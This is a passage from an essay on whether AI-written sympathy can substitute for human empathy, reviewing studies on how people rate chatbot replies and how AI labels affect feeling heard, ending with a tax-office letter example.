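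Even when an office has fair rules and makes accurate decisions, a person in trouble may still want to feel that somebody has listened. Language models are surprisingly good at giving people this feeling. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 195 health questions that volunteer doctors had already answered on an online forum. Health professionals who did not know the source of each answer rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the doctors'. However, the chatbot had the advantage of writing about four times as much, the raters were not the patients, and busy volunteers on a forum are a low standard to beat.

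Other researchers have tested the effect of a reply's wording separately from the effect of who people think wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin and colleagues found that people felt more heard after reading a model's reply to their troubles than after reading a human's, but felt less heard if they believed a machine had written the reply. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave participants replies written by a model and told some of them that the author was a person. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did.

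Labelling a reply as AI-written does not always cancel its advantage. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) found that people rated a model's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis workers, even when they knew who had written each one. But these people were judging replies to somebody else. It is probably easier to find a machine's reply compassionate when the trouble is not your own. Surveys that ask whether people prefer a human or an algorithm to decide have the same weakness.

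The psychologist Anat Perry, a co-author of the study by Rubin and colleagues, argues that human empathy is valuable partly because it is limited. A friend who spends an hour on your problem could have spent it on something else, so the hour shows that you matter to her. A chatbot gives everyone the same attention and gives up almost nothing to do so. Michael Inzlicht and colleagues reply, in *In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024), that people's empathy runs out and favours those who resemble them, but a machine's empathy need not do either. The reaction to the Croat and the Serb is at least consistent with their point.

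Which view is right may depend on what the person wants the sympathy for. Someone who is lonely at three in the morning may benefit from kind words even if a machine wrote them. A parent facing a €12,000 bill has more reason to care whether an official's sympathy is sincere, because an official who is moved may try to help, as Palmen did. A machine's kind words give her no such hope unless the office has also given it the power to reduce the bill, which would matter more than anything it wrote.

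Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that even a machine with feelings would not be enough, because it would never have to live under the rules it applied. Someone who shares their view could feel insulted by even a very sympathetic letter from a tax office's computer. The office also has a reason not to say who wrote the letter, since the label experiments found that similar words comfort people more when they think a person chose them. If a parent later learned the truth, she would know that nobody at the office had thought about her case, and that the office had wanted her to believe somebody had.
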